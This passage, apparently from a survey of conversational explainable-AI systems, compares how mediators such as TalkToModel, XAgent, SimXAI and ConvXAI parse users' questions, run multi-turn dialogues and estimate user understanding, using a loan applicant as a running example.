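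To set up TalkToModel for a new dataset, the program adds the dataset's feature names to the grammar. It then fills the blanks in 687 question templates with those names and a selection of values, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 questions paired with correct commands. The language model T5 trains on these pairs. When T5 translates a user's question, the program sets the probability of any continuation that the grammar doesn't allow to zero. Slack and colleagues call this "guided decoding", and it ensures that the program can run every command.

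A command can be valid and still not match the user's question. For numerical features, the grammar accepts only numbers that appear in the question. "What if my income were higher?" contains no number, so T5 has no new value to use for income. It would have to write some other grammatical command, perhaps one that reports how important income is, and the applicant would get an accurate answer to a question they didn't ask.

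TalkToModel has two operations for follow-up questions. One retrieves the last filter, so the user can keep asking about the same person or group. The other retrieves the last operation that was not a filter, so the user can repeat an analysis on different people. But T5 translates each question without the earlier ones in its input, so it has to infer the feature in "And if it were 60,000?" from that question alone. One of Slack and colleagues' test questions, "What if they were twenty years older?", is easier because "older" shows that the feature is age.

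Nguyen and colleagues describe this going wrong with a model that predicts diabetes. A user asked "What if the glucose was 50?" and then "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set body mass index to 105 and reported that the patient was now likely to have diabetes. With only glucose changed to 105, the model still predicted no diabetes. TalkToModel's reply stated both values it had used, so an attentive user could have noticed the mistake. The equivalent mistake for the applicant might be to keep the old income and set the number of open loans to 60,000.

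TalkToModel writes its replies by inserting results into templates. This prevents it from inventing findings, but the replies can sound repetitive and mechanical.

### Question types with blanks to fill

X-Agent interprets a user's question by classifying it. It follows the design of GUS, a 1977 dialogue system whose architecture underlies most commercial digital assistants. In this design, the type of question is the "intent", and the details the system needs to answer it are "slots".

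X-Agent first replaces any feature names in the user's question with a placeholder, so the applicant's question becomes "What if my FEATURE were higher?" It then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network picks the most likely question from the bank. If the network gives that question a probability below 0.5, X-Agent asks the user to rephrase.

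The network needs examples of how people might word each question, and no such collection existed. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3 write 310 paraphrases, asked seven people with a background in machine learning to rate how close each paraphrase was to the original, and kept those with an average rating of at least 4 out of 6. Training on the paraphrases raised the network's accuracy from 55 to 72 per cent. X-Agent still assumes that users type feature names exactly as they appear in the dataset. If an applicant asked about "salary" instead of "income", X-Agent would not replace the word with a placeholder.

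X-Agent's designers also assumed that every question contains all the information needed to answer it, so they left out the component that tracks the conversation. X-Agent therefore cannot connect the follow-up about 60,000 to an earlier question. *XAgent*, a 2024 successor by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert demonstrated on German credit data, adds a dialogue manager with four states. XAgent first collects the user's record one entry at a time in the input state, then answers questions in the explanation state. If a question lacks a detail, XAgent enters the missing-data state and asks for it. If the network cannot match the question with enough confidence, XAgent enters the suggestion state and lists the five most similar questions from the bank.

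XAgent could respond to "What if my income were higher?" by asking for a value. The follow-up "And if it were 60,000?" is harder because it contains little of the original question to match. When Nguyen and colleagues later tried the agent on a loan decision, it apologised and offered a list of alternatives even when asked "Why?" straight after the prediction.

XAgent also uses a language model, Llama-2, to make its template answers sound more natural. The designers instruct Llama-2 to change only the wording and not to add or omit anything. For questions about the meaning of a term, Llama-2 writes the whole answer. The designers acknowledge that Llama-2 may make things up, but they prefer an inaccurate definition to an interruption in the conversation.

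InterroLang (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adapted from TalkToModel, explains models that classify text. One small network identifies the intent of the user's question, and another labels the slots, such as which text the user means or how many examples to show. InterroLang stores the user's previous operations and the ID of the last text discussed. If two intents both get very high scores, or a required slot is empty, it asks the user to clarify.

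InterroLang takes phrases such as "this sample" and "it" to mean the last record mentioned. This works for "Show me a counterfactual for it." But in "And if it were 60,000?", "it" means the income, not the applicant's record. InterroLang has no slots for a numerical feature and its new value because its inputs are texts. A bank could add those slots and a rule for deciding whether "it" refers to a record or a feature. The bank would then need more rules for "the other one", "double that" and all the other ways people refer back to what they have said.

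### SimXAI's language model and functions

SimXAI replaces the trained parser, the dialogue rules and the reply templates with one language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 already trained to use tools. The developers don't train it further, but give it a written description of what each function does, when to call it, what arguments it takes and what it returns. The model also receives the whole conversation so far, so it can use the earlier question about income to interpret the follow-up.

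If the what-if function takes a record, a feature and a value, SimXAI handles "And if it were 60,000?" as follows:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from its own knowledge. This question does need one.
2. It selects the what-if function.
3. It extracts what it can from the question, which gives a value of 60,000 but no record or feature.
4. It searches the conversation for the missing arguments and finds the applicant's record and the word "income".
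5. If anything is still missing, it asks the user and adds the answer to the conversation. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the arguments are complete. Here nothing is missing.
6. Ordinary code runs the function with the completed arguments, and the credit model returns 35.
7. The language model writes a reply based on the question, the conversation and the result.

The conversation doesn't include a value for the opening question, so SimXAI should ask the user how much higher the income would be. The bank could make this unnecessary by adding a function that draws an ICE curve and stating in the specification that the language model should use the curve when the user gives no value.

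The specification should also state whether a new change replaces the previous one or adds to it. If the applicant has just asked about having three loans, "And if my income were 60,000?" could mean an income of 60,000 with three loans or with the current five, so the agent has to state in its reply which record the model scored.

Letting the language model answer without calling a function creates another problem. "Would a higher income help?" could be about lending in general or about this credit model. If the language model treats it as general, it will answer from what it learned in training, much as the chatbot did when it blamed missed payments. Even when SimXAI calls a function, its reply can misstate the result, though over 91 per cent of its replies in tests matched the function's output.

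*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool-calling system, which explains forecasts of a building's electricity use. It has 20 functions, and its language model must list the ones it will run and describe the plan in plain language. In the applicant's case, the description might be "I will predict the score for this record with an income of 60,000." A user who sees "60,000 open loans" instead can tell that the plan is wrong and ignore the answer.

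The functions run on the developer's own server, so a bank could keep its customer data and credit model there. The outside company that runs the language model would still receive the applicant's questions. The developers only had to rewrite the function specifications to move the system from electricity forecasts to a model of heart disease, whereas TalkToModel would have needed retraining on new data.

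### How often the systems choose the right computation

Researchers test this step by giving a system questions for which they already know the correct computation. The share it gets right is its parsing accuracy. The developers report the following results:

| System | Test questions | Accuracy | What had to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | about 200 on credit | 63.5% | whole command |
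| TalkToModel | 146 on reoffending | 66.4% | whole command |
| TalkToModel | 190 on diabetes | 76.8% | whole command |
| X-Agent | 329 wordings of 52 question types | 72% | question type |
| InterroLang | users' questions about three text models | 79.3%, 84.3% and 83.9% | whole command |
| SimXAI | 462 single questions | 86% | function only |
| SimXAI | 26 questions in short dialogues | 88% | function only |
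| SimXAI | 40 questions in long dialogues about sentiment | 92.5% | function only |
| SimXAI | 31 questions in long dialogues about heart rate | 96% | function only |
| Explainability Assistant | two overlapping sets of 100 | 94% and 93% | functions and arguments |

These percentages come from different questions and different standards, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Among the systems that produce a runnable command, SimXAI has the most lenient standard, because it doesn't cover the command's arguments. TalkToModel's mistake over glucose and body mass index would count as correct under this standard, since a what-if calculation was the right choice.

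To test TalkToModel, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each dataset and paid crowdworkers to reword them. Accuracy depended heavily on whether T5's training data included the same combination of operations. On the credit data, T5 correctly translated 74.6 per cent of questions with familiar combinations, but only 44.6 per cent of those with new ones. Krjutškov and colleagues compare their 94 per cent with TalkToModel's 76.8 per cent on the diabetes data. TalkToModel's result on the credit data, which is closest to the applicant's case, was 13 points lower than on diabetes.

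In early work, small, specially trained models did better than larger general ones. The smallest T5 outperformed GPT-J, a language model that has about a hundred times as many parameters and learned the task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-J scored at most 45 per cent on each of the three datasets. InterroLang's specially trained networks also beat a much larger general model on questions typed by participants in its user study. Feldhus and colleagues still considered the problem far from solved.

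SimXAI's single questions come from two existing datasets. CoXQL tests whether a system can interpret requests for explanations, and Compass tests whether it can also pick out text that the user wants explained. To create short dialogues, Nguyen and colleagues grouped related Compass questions and replaced repeated texts with words such as "it". GPT-5.1 wrote the long dialogues. For some of them, its instructions included the 11 function specifications, which may have made the questions fit the functions unusually well. Five members of the research group rated the users' side of these dialogues 3.75 out of 5 for realism on average.

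Nguyen and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher in dialogues because the context helped the language model interpret the questions. That is possible, but the dialogues also used different questions, and the dialogue sets are very small. The 92.5 per cent accuracy means three mistakes in 40 questions, and the 96 per cent seems to mean one in 31. A better test would give the system the same questions with and without the earlier conversation.

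Tool calling in the Explainability Assistant worked much better with some language models than with others. Krjutškov and colleagues tested four models with the same functions. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94 and 93 per cent on the two sets, compared with 74 and 79 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 78 and 74 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The weaker models did about as well as TalkToModel had on diabetes, though on different questions. Two AI models wrote most of the test questions, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

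### Changing only the conversational layer

Parsing accuracy does not show whether users benefit. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues built a second version of TalkToModel in which SimXAI replaced the original conversational layer. Both versions used the same diabetes data, prediction model and explanation methods.

Thirty lay people recruited online used both versions in random order. With each, they had to answer nine multiple-choice questions by chatting with the system. Some questions were about the dataset or a patient's record. Others were about what the model predicted for a patient, which features mattered most, or what the prediction would be if a feature rose or fell to a given value. Some followed on from the previous question, as the applicant's second question does. The patients and values differed between the two versions so that participants could not reuse their answers.

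| Result | Original TalkToModel | TalkToModel with SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, excluding "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per participant | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes per participant | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

The figures of 92.1 and 59.0 per cent leave out the 24 times participants chose "unable to answer" with each version. If these count as wrong, the improvement is still about 31 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of turns per correct answer halved mainly because participants got more answers right, 227 against 138. Their conversations were only about a fifth shorter.

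Twenty-four of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI, five preferred the original and one had no preference. On a five-point scale, they rated SimXAI 4.37 and the original 3.13 for keeping track of the conversation, and 4.60 and 3.33 for clear communication. The original scored slightly higher on response time, but that difference could be due to chance.

Both versions drew on the same explanations, so the improvement must come from the conversational layer. But SimXAI interprets questions differently from TalkToModel, has access to the whole conversation, writes its own replies, and uses a newer and larger language model than TalkToModel's parser. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. Testing TalkToModel's grammar with a newer language model would show how much of the improvement comes from tool calling.

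The size of the improvement probably also depends on the questions. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included some that needed several turns, which TalkToModel handles worst. The original version did much better in Slack and colleagues' own study, where healthcare workers correctly answered 91.8 per cent of the questions they completed about a model of the same diabetes data.

Neither version was a static display, so the study does not show that dialogue is better than a chart or dashboard. It also tested whether people could get correct information from the system, but not whether they could apply it to new cases. A participant could answer every question by copying the mediator's replies without being able to predict the model's output for another patient.

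Krjutškov and colleagues compared the Explainability Assistant with a dashboard, but with only three people, all energy specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience. Each answered five questions with the dashboard and then five similar ones with the assistant. Together they got 14 of the 15 questions right with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant. All three gave the assistant top marks for ease of use and said they would use it again. Because they always used the dashboard first, practice may have helped them with the assistant. They also sometimes found the dashboard's visual overview useful for orienting themselves.

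## Running the dialogue over several turns

After answering a question, a mediator has to decide what to do next. If it has just told the applicant that five open loans lowered the score most, it could wait for another question, offer a counterfactual, ask whether the answer made sense, or end the conversation. The right choice depends on the kind of conversation and who is leading it.

### Explaining, persuading and negotiating

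The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify dialogues by their starting situation and their aim. An information-seeking dialogue starts because one party knows something the other does not. A persuasion dialogue starts from conflicting opinions and aims to resolve them, and a negotiation starts from conflicting interests and aims at a deal. Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, treat explaining a model's prediction as an information-seeking dialogue.

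A real applicant may not stay within that type of dialogue. If the applicant offers to close one loan in return for a score of 45, the conversation has become a negotiation. The mediator can report what the model returns for four loans, but it cannot make a deal. If the applicant calls the score unfair, the conversation moves towards persuasion, and a mediator that tries to win the argument is no longer explaining the prediction.

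Walton's model of explanation has a second stage, the "examination", which tests whether the explanation succeeded. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) considered this model too idealised and instead derived one from transcripts in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### A protocol derived from transcripts

Madumal and colleagues collected 398 explanation dialogues: 145 from Supreme Court transcripts, 118 from journalists' interviews, 85 from conversations with chatbots, and 50 from question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They labelled each passage by hand, for example as a "why" question or an acknowledgement, then grouped the labels and worked out which moves could follow which.

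The resulting protocol has two states, explanation and argument:

| State | Moves allowed | Moves that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | explain, acknowledge, explain further, ask a question in return | an acknowledgement or an explanation |
| Argument | accept the argument, counter it, explain further | an acceptance or a counter-argument |

If the dialogue opens with a question, the explainer either answers it or asks for clarification. After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the explanation resumes when the argument ends. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

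Under this protocol, the applicant might open by asking why the score is 31. The mediator answers briefly that the five open loans lowered it most. The applicant asks about closing two of them, and the mediator explains that the model returns 42 for three loans. The applicant then objects that two of the loans are already paid off, which opens an argument. The mediator counters that the bank's record still lists five, so 31 is the model's score for that record, and tells the applicant to ask the bank to check the record. The applicant accepts this and thanks the mediator, which closes the dialogue.

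The protocol restricts the type of each move but not its content. It would also allow a much worse conversation, in which the mediator answered the question about closing loans by reading out all six attributions. A mediator therefore also needs a policy for choosing what to explain.

To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. A program predicted the opponent's plans, partly from eye movements, and a hidden researcher put its predictions and reasons into words. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five did not fit because moves overlapped, for example when a player asked a follow-up question and began to argue before getting an answer. But the hidden researcher was following the protocol, so one side of every dialogue fitted it by design. The test also did not measure whether players understood the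 predictions better.

In the transcripts, people often argued with human explainers, except in the Reddit sessions, but hardly ever with chatbots. If bank customers behave the same way, many who doubt an explanation will leave without objecting.

### How people explain things to each other

*Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) studies a video series in which each expert explains one topic to five people: a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert. The corpus has 65 dialogues on 13 topics, such as black holes and blockchain. Five annotators gave each of the 1,550 turns one of ten labels for its explanatory move.

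Some of these moves are missing from Madumal and colleagues' protocol. The labels include testing what the listener already knows and whether the listener has understood. In the conversation about blockchain, for example, the expert checked what the child knew before explaining anything. The experts also adapted to their listeners, and avoided related topics when talking to children. The experts' turns were about twice as long as their listeners', at 44 words against 22.

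Even trained annotators found it hard to tell the moves apart. Their agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A mediator that has to recognise moves as they happen will face the same ambiguity. The corpus also has no test of what the listeners learned, so we can't tell from it which of the experts' moves work. And the conversations were filmed, between people who had agreed to discuss science, so the listeners had no personal decision at stake, such as a loan application.

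*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to a mediator's task, because its participants explained the predictions of a real model. Seventy-four people each rated ten pieces of music, and simple statistical models estimated their personality traits from the ratings. The researchers then paired participants in a chat. One person saw the results, along with charts of how each musical preference contributed, and had to explain them to the other. Only 13 of the 35 dialogues dealt with the reasons for a prediction, so the findings rest on few conversations.

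The explainers usually cited a fact about the listener, such as a preference for acoustic music, and left out the general rule linking it to the trait. Listeners seemed able to supply the rule themselves. A related thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, which includes medical experts in clinical settings, also found that people often explain a judgement as a claim with supporting reasons.

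Leaving out the rule can mislead the applicant when the model does not follow a simple one. If the mediator says only that five loans lowered the score, the applicant will probably infer that fewer loans are always better. But on the applicant's ICE curve, closing the last two loans lowers the score from 43 to 36. The mediator should therefore add briefly when having fewer loans stops helping.

Some listeners asked questions that assumed something false. One asked "Why am i neurotisk" after a score of −1.2, which was below the median, and the explainer pointed out the minus sign. An applicant who asks why late payments lowered their score so much makes the same kind of mistake if the model does not use late payments, as is the case here. Few mediators can catch such mistakes. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* cites a review of 15 conversational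 systems, none of which could identify and correct a false assumption in a user's request.

Other questions had no answer in the charts. One listener asked whether a particular answer, such as mildly disliking death metal, had led to the result. The explainer replied that only the accumulated preferences were visible, and the listener said this made things a lot clearer. Admitting that an answer is unavailable can teach the user something about the model. Other explainers offered their own theories instead, including one that linked neuroticism to death metal, which was not among the model's features.

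### Who leads the conversation

In a user-led dialogue, the mediator only answers questions. TalkToModel largely works this way. User-led dialogue suits people who know what they want to ask, but an applicant who has never heard of counterfactuals may not think to ask for one. In a mediator-led dialogue, the program sets the order, as XAgent does when it collects the user's record one entry at a time. This ensures that nothing is left out, but users may have to go through material they don't need. In a mixed-initiative dialogue, either side can introduce the next topic.

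*ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) built a mixed-initiative mediator for researchers writing paper abstracts. It explains two models. One labels the role of each sentence, such as background, purpose or method, and is right about 75 per cent of the time. The other scores how well the sentence's style matches papers from the writer's target conference.

Shen and colleagues began with a trial version that offered eight types of explanation through buttons. Seven people tried it while a researcher played the part of the agent. They liked having a choice but were often overwhelmed by the number of options. One spent so long working out what each explanation meant that they forgot what they wanted to write. From this feedback and from research on human conversation, the team drew four design principles:

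- Multifaceted: the mediator offers several types of explanation, but gives an overview before the details.
- Mixed initiative: the mediator suggests next steps as well as answering questions.
- Context-aware drill-down: users can ask for more detail without repeating what they have already said.
- Controllability: users get a default explanation and can then change its settings.

ConvXAI opens with a list of suggested edits. Suppose it suggests that the third sentence should give background, although the model labels it as a statement of purpose. The writer selects the sentence, asks how confident the model is, and learns that its confidence is about 0.95. The writer then asks how to change the label. The mediator has stored its earlier suggestion, so it rewrites the sentence as background without asking which label the writer wants. If the writer then asks for similar published sentences,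 the mediator shows three statements of purpose by default. The writer can type "2 + background" to get two background sentences instead.

Shen and colleagues compared ConvXAI with a display that put all the explanations in panels that users could open and close. Most of the 13 participants in the first study found ConvXAI more useful for understanding the feedback and improving their writing. Eight of the 13 returned for a second study, in which the researchers assessed the abstracts they wrote. The total of 21 users in the paper's abstract appears to count these eight twice. Both systems helped people write better according to automatic scores, and Shen and colleagues report that ConvXAI particularly helped writing quality. However, the human judges' ratings did not match the automatic scores.

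The comparison favours the combination of dialogue, suggestions and memory. It cannot show how much the mediator's suggestions contributed, because the panels had none of the three. A better way to measure that would be to compare ConvXAI with a version that answered questions but never made suggestions.

### Adding knowledge about lending

An attribution shows the applicant that open loans lowered the score. The applicant may then ask why loans should matter, and the model contains no answer. In *Enhancing Model Transparency*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2024) gave their mediator domain knowledge, meaning general facts about the subject of the prediction, arranged as argument trees. At the top of each tree is the claim that a feature matters for the outcome, and the statements below support or attack that claim. The mediator shows the attributions first, then moves to the tree, and offers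 a counterfactual if the tree has nothing suitable.

The mediator can give an answer that is sensible as a remark about banking but doesn't explain the model. In one sample dialogue, a user asks why a high credit amount increases the chance of acceptance. The mediator replies that larger loans may pose higher risks for lenders, which is a reason for the opposite effect.

Thirty-two people used the system, once with predictions about credit and once with predictions about who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Half got a model trained normally, and the other half got a "false" model trained with every outcome reversed. Feustel and colleagues expected domain knowledge to help people notice the false model's mistakes. Participants asked for it in only 44 per cent of the dialogues that offered it, and their ratings did not differ significantly between dialogues with domain knowledge and those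 without. Only five dialogues combined the false model with domain knowledge, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

In the follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025), the mediator showed the attributions and then asked whether the user wanted to know more about why the top feature was relevant. Domain knowledge came up in 76 per cent of the dialogues where the mediator offered it. Part of the rise may be due to the switch from a *Titanic* model to a diabetes model, but the direct offer probably explains much of it.

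Offering domain knowledge also drew users away from counterfactuals, which they saw in 36 per cent of dialogues when domain knowledge was available and 71 per cent when it was not. The mediator's policy must have contributed to this difference, because it fell back on counterfactuals only when it had no domain knowledge to give. This would serve the applicant poorly, since general remarks about why lenders dislike debt would replace the explanation that shows how to reach 50.

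### When people agree with a wrong model

The 2025 study had 80 participants, who rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with the model's decisions and how plausible they found them. The average agreement was as follows:

| Dialogue | False model | Normal model | Normal minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, without domain knowledge | 3.30 | 3.56 | 0.26 |
| Credit, with domain knowledge | 4.15 | 3.67 | −0.48 |
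| Diabetes, without domain knowledge | 3.13 | 3.62 | 0.49 |
| Diabetes, with domain knowledge | 3.12 | 4.19 | 1.07 |

The last column is a better guide than agreement alone to whether an explanation helps, because a good explanation should widen the gap in agreement between a sound model and a broken one. With domain knowledge, the gap widened for diabetes and reversed for credit. In the credit task, agreement rose for the false model, which had learned to approve the applicants it should reject. This increase was the only difference that remained significant after Feustel and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

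These differences are fragile. Users chose whether to hear domain knowledge, and those who asked for it or accepted it, in 61 dialogues, may already have been more inclined to agree than users in the other 99. Only 13 dialogues combined the false credit model with domain knowledge. The researchers also made twelve comparisons on these two questions but corrected for only three at a time, and the credit result would not be significant after a correction for all twelve.

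There is nevertheless good reason to expect domain knowledge to hide errors. A claim such as "savings are relevant to getting credit" is true both of a model that rewards savings and of one that penalises them. Hearing it defended makes the decision sound considered but doesn't help the user tell the two models apart. A useful statement would give the direction of the effect in this model and compare it with what lenders normally expect. The user of the false model could then see that it counts savings against applicants.

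*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* suggests that a mediator using outside knowledge should name the source of each statement. The mediator could tell the applicant that the model gives lower scores for five loans than for three, that the model contains no reason for this, and that lenders generally worry about borrowers who owe money in several places. These studies did not test whether applicants would distinguish statements about the model from outside knowledge.

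### Knowing when an explanation is finished

Feldhus and colleagues' loop runs until the explainee is satisfied, and Madumal and colleagues treat an acknowledgement as a sign that the explainee has understood. Both rules are easy to program but can end a conversation too early.

One of the personality dialogues illustrates the problem. The explainer misread a chart and gave the wrong musical preferences as the reason for a low openness score. The listener was doubtful but replied "ok, I see", meaning something like "go on", and the conversation moved on to other traits. Some turns later, the listener admitted to having trouble understanding the openness score, but the explainer did not respond to this and went on to the next trait.

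Silence is even harder to interpret. In most of Madumal and colleagues' sources, dialogues usually ended with an explanation, with no reply to show how the explainee reacted. Mathur and Desai imagine a 72-year-old woman who asks her health app why it wants her to see a doctor. The app replies with blood pressure averages and an adherence score. She reads the message twice, puts her phone down and never mentions it to the doctor. A log of the conversation would show her question and an accurate answer, but not what she did afterwards.

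In Walton's examination stage, the explainee has to demonstrate understanding. The mediator could ask the applicant what the score would be with no open loans, and continue explaining if the answer is far from 36. Estimating what applicants know from such replies is a separate task, and many would resent being tested. A sensible compromise is to check only when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, for example when the applicant is about to close a loan. Otherwise, the mediator can name one important question that the conversation hasn't covered and let the applicant decide whether to stop.

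### When the user rejects an explanation

In Stepin and colleagues' model, a dissatisfied user can ask for an alternative explanation, and their pilot study recorded many such requests. In their example dialogue, a program that identifies beer styles classifies a beer as Blanche and says that it would be Porter if its colour were brown. When the user is not quite satisfied, the program replies that the beer would be Porter if its colour were brown and its strength were "session". The user then declares trust in the prediction and the dialogue ends. But the second explanation only adds a condition to the first, and if a brown colour is enough by itself, that condition is unnecessary.

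A more serious problem with offering alternatives until the user accepts one is that this selects explanations by how much the user likes them, as the filter trained on crowdworkers' approval did. The last explanation offered may be the least faithful. A mediator should find out why the user objects to an explanation before replacing it.

An applicant who rejects "your five open loans lowered the score most" may simply not understand it. Repeating the sentence will not help. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct algebra explanation three times, although her difficulty is with an earlier step that the explanation takes for granted. The mediator should change its approach, perhaps by showing the scores for five, four and three loans. (Repairing a specific wrong inference takes further steps.)

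If the applicant understands the statement but finds it useless because they want a way to reach 50, the mediator should give a different type of explanation. If the applicant doesn't believe the statement, the mediator can offer evidence by running the model on a record the applicant chooses. If the applicant accepts that the model works this way but thinks it shouldn't, no explanation will settle the matter. The mediator should then leave its explanation unchanged and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision with a person at the bank.

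### Letting users correct the model

Some objections are correct, and a system that discards them wastes information. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues set out principles for explanatory debugging, in which a program shows users the reasons for its predictions, users correct the reasons they think are wrong, and the program adjusts its model. The approach suits software that learns one person's preferences, such as a program that sorts email, because users decide which folder a message belongs in.

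Credit scoring lacks this advantage. The applicant has no special authority on whether people with five loans repay their debts, and a change to the model affects every other customer. Suppose the bank turns down 100 applicants, of whom 80 would have failed to repay. If all 100 tell the mediator that the decision was wrong and the bank retrains the model on their answers, 80 of the 100 corrections will be false. Customers whom the model wrongly approved would have no motive to report the mistake.

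Users with no stake in the outcome might not do much better. In the 2025 study, average agreement without domain knowledge was only 0.26 points lower for the false credit model than for the normal one. If the researchers had retrained the models on those opinions, they would have had little evidence of which model needed fixing.

A bank can still use objections if it separates errors in the record, *x*, from errors in the model, *f*. The applicant who has paid off two loans is disputing *x*. Once staff confirm the payments and correct the entry, the same model returns 42. When applicants object to *f*, staff can collect the complaints and look for a pattern, then test any proposed change on the repayment histories of customers left out of the retraining data. The mediator can pass on a complaint about *f*, but it should not tell the applicant that the model has learned from it.

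## Estimating what the user understands

When the applicant replies "ok, I see" to an explanation of the score, the mediator has to estimate how likely it is that they understood it. The applicant's mental model is their picture of how the credit model works. The user model is the mediator's estimate of the applicant, including that picture. If the applicant believes that missed payments lowered the score when they had no effect, the mental model is wrong. The user model is also wrong if the mediator assumes the applicant knows the payments had no effect, and the mediator will then leave the mistake uncorrected.

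The mediator cannot observe the mental model. It has to infer it from the applicant's questions, replies and silences, then use the estimate to choose what to say next. A user model for the applicant might contain four kinds of entry:

| Kind of entry | Example | Effect on the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has never dealt with a credit model | Define "share of available credit in use" |
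| Goal | Wants a score of 50 | Offer a counterfactual |
| Fact grasped | Probably knows that the five loans lowered the score most | Don't repeat it |
| False belief | Probably thinks that missed payments lowered the score | Show the score with a perfect payment record |

Some entries hardly change during a conversation, while others may change with every reply. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) distinguishes a person's lasting knowledge and traits from their present understanding and intentions. It adds that the task determines what is worth tracking. For example, a listener's mood matters more in a pep talk than in an explanation.

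### EDGE and its stereotypes

Cawsey's early program EDGE explained electronic circuits, so its user model covered knowledge of circuits and not beliefs about an AI's predictions. Cawsey (1991), in *Generating Interactive Explanations*, started from the problem that a complex explanation does not fit into one reply, so the program has to adjust it along the way. Carberry, in *Explanation and Interaction*, a review of Cawsey's book of the same name, describes how the user model contributes:

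1. The user states their level of expertise. EDGE fills in the user model from a stereotype, which lists the concepts that people at that level typically know.
2. EDGE checks which background concepts the explanation requires. It leaves out those the user already knows, and it can ask about a concept if it needs to know before choosing an explanation.
3. EDGE gives part of the explanation and uses the response to update the entry for that concept. The response can also change the user's presumed level of expertise, which alters the entries for other concepts.
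4. If the explanation fails, EDGE withdraws an assumption about what the user knew or explains the point in a different way.

A mediator could treat the applicant similarly. If they say they know nothing about lending, it starts by defining every term. If they then use "credit utilisation" correctly, it raises its estimate of their expertise and stops defining related terms. The mediator can therefore ask far fewer questions, but it may also skip definitions the applicant needs, because they may have learned that one term from an advertisement.

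EDGE's user model is an "overlay", which marks the parts of the program's knowledge that the user shares. An overlay can record that a credit applicant has not learned something, but not that they hold a false belief such as "missed payments lowered my score". Designers of tutoring software have dealt with this by adding a catalogue of common errors, known as a buggy model. A bank could compile one from customers' complaints, but it would have to update the catalogue whenever the credit model changed.

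Cawsey evaluated EDGE, mainly to find improvements, by having people use it to learn about four circuits and then fill in a questionnaire. The review describes no comparison with a version without the user model. EDGE's users also replied through menus, so the program did not have to interpret free text.

In preparatory work, Cawsey collected explanations of circuits that people gave with and without interaction, and found that the content was very similar. A good written explanation may therefore already contain most of what a mediator would say. A user model might help most by letting the mediator leave out what the user already knows and notice where they get lost.

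### How much a reply reveals

EDGE's user model sorts concepts into a few categories. A mediator can instead give each point a probability and update it with Bayes' rule. Write *G* for "the applicant grasps this point" and *r* for their reply:

P(G | r) = P(r | G) P(G) / [ P(r | G) P(G) + P(r | not G) P(not G) ]

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the point is that closing loans eventually stops helping. The mediator starts with a probability of 0.40 that the applicant grasps it, and asks them to predict the score with no open loans. An applicant who grasps the point answers correctly with probability 0.90, and one who does not has a 0.25 chance of guessing right. After a correct answer, the estimate is

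(0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.51 = 0.71

Suppose the mediator had explained the point without asking anything, and the applicant had said "I see". People who understand say this with probability 0.95, but those who don't also say it with probability 0.70. The estimate rises only to 0.38 / 0.80 = 0.475. The same calculation works for the other possible replies:

| Reply | Probability if they grasp the point | Probability if they don't | New estimate |
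|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Wrong prediction | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| "I see" | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| Any reply other than "I see" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

"I see" is weak evidence that the user understands. With these numbers, it would take five of them to outweigh one correct prediction, and only if each were independent evidence. They may not be, since someone who says it once out of politeness will probably say it again. A missing "I see" is much more informative, so a mediator should pay attention when a usually agreeable user hesitates.

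A correct prediction is stronger evidence of understanding when the answer is harder to guess. The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, such as 26, 36, 46 and 56. If the mediator asked only whether the score would rise or fall, that chance would be 0.50, and a correct answer would raise the estimate to just 0.55. Having four options also makes a wrong answer more informative. An applicant who picks 56 probably thinks that fewer loans are always better, whereas one who picks 26 has made some other mistake.

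A test question interrupts the conversation. Feldhus and colleagues note that researchers usually set such prediction tests after the conversation, but argue that a rigorous evaluation would assess the user's understanding frequently. The mediator can make the interruption less like an exam by asking which change the applicant wants to try first. If the applicant chooses to close all five loans, that is some evidence of the same false belief.

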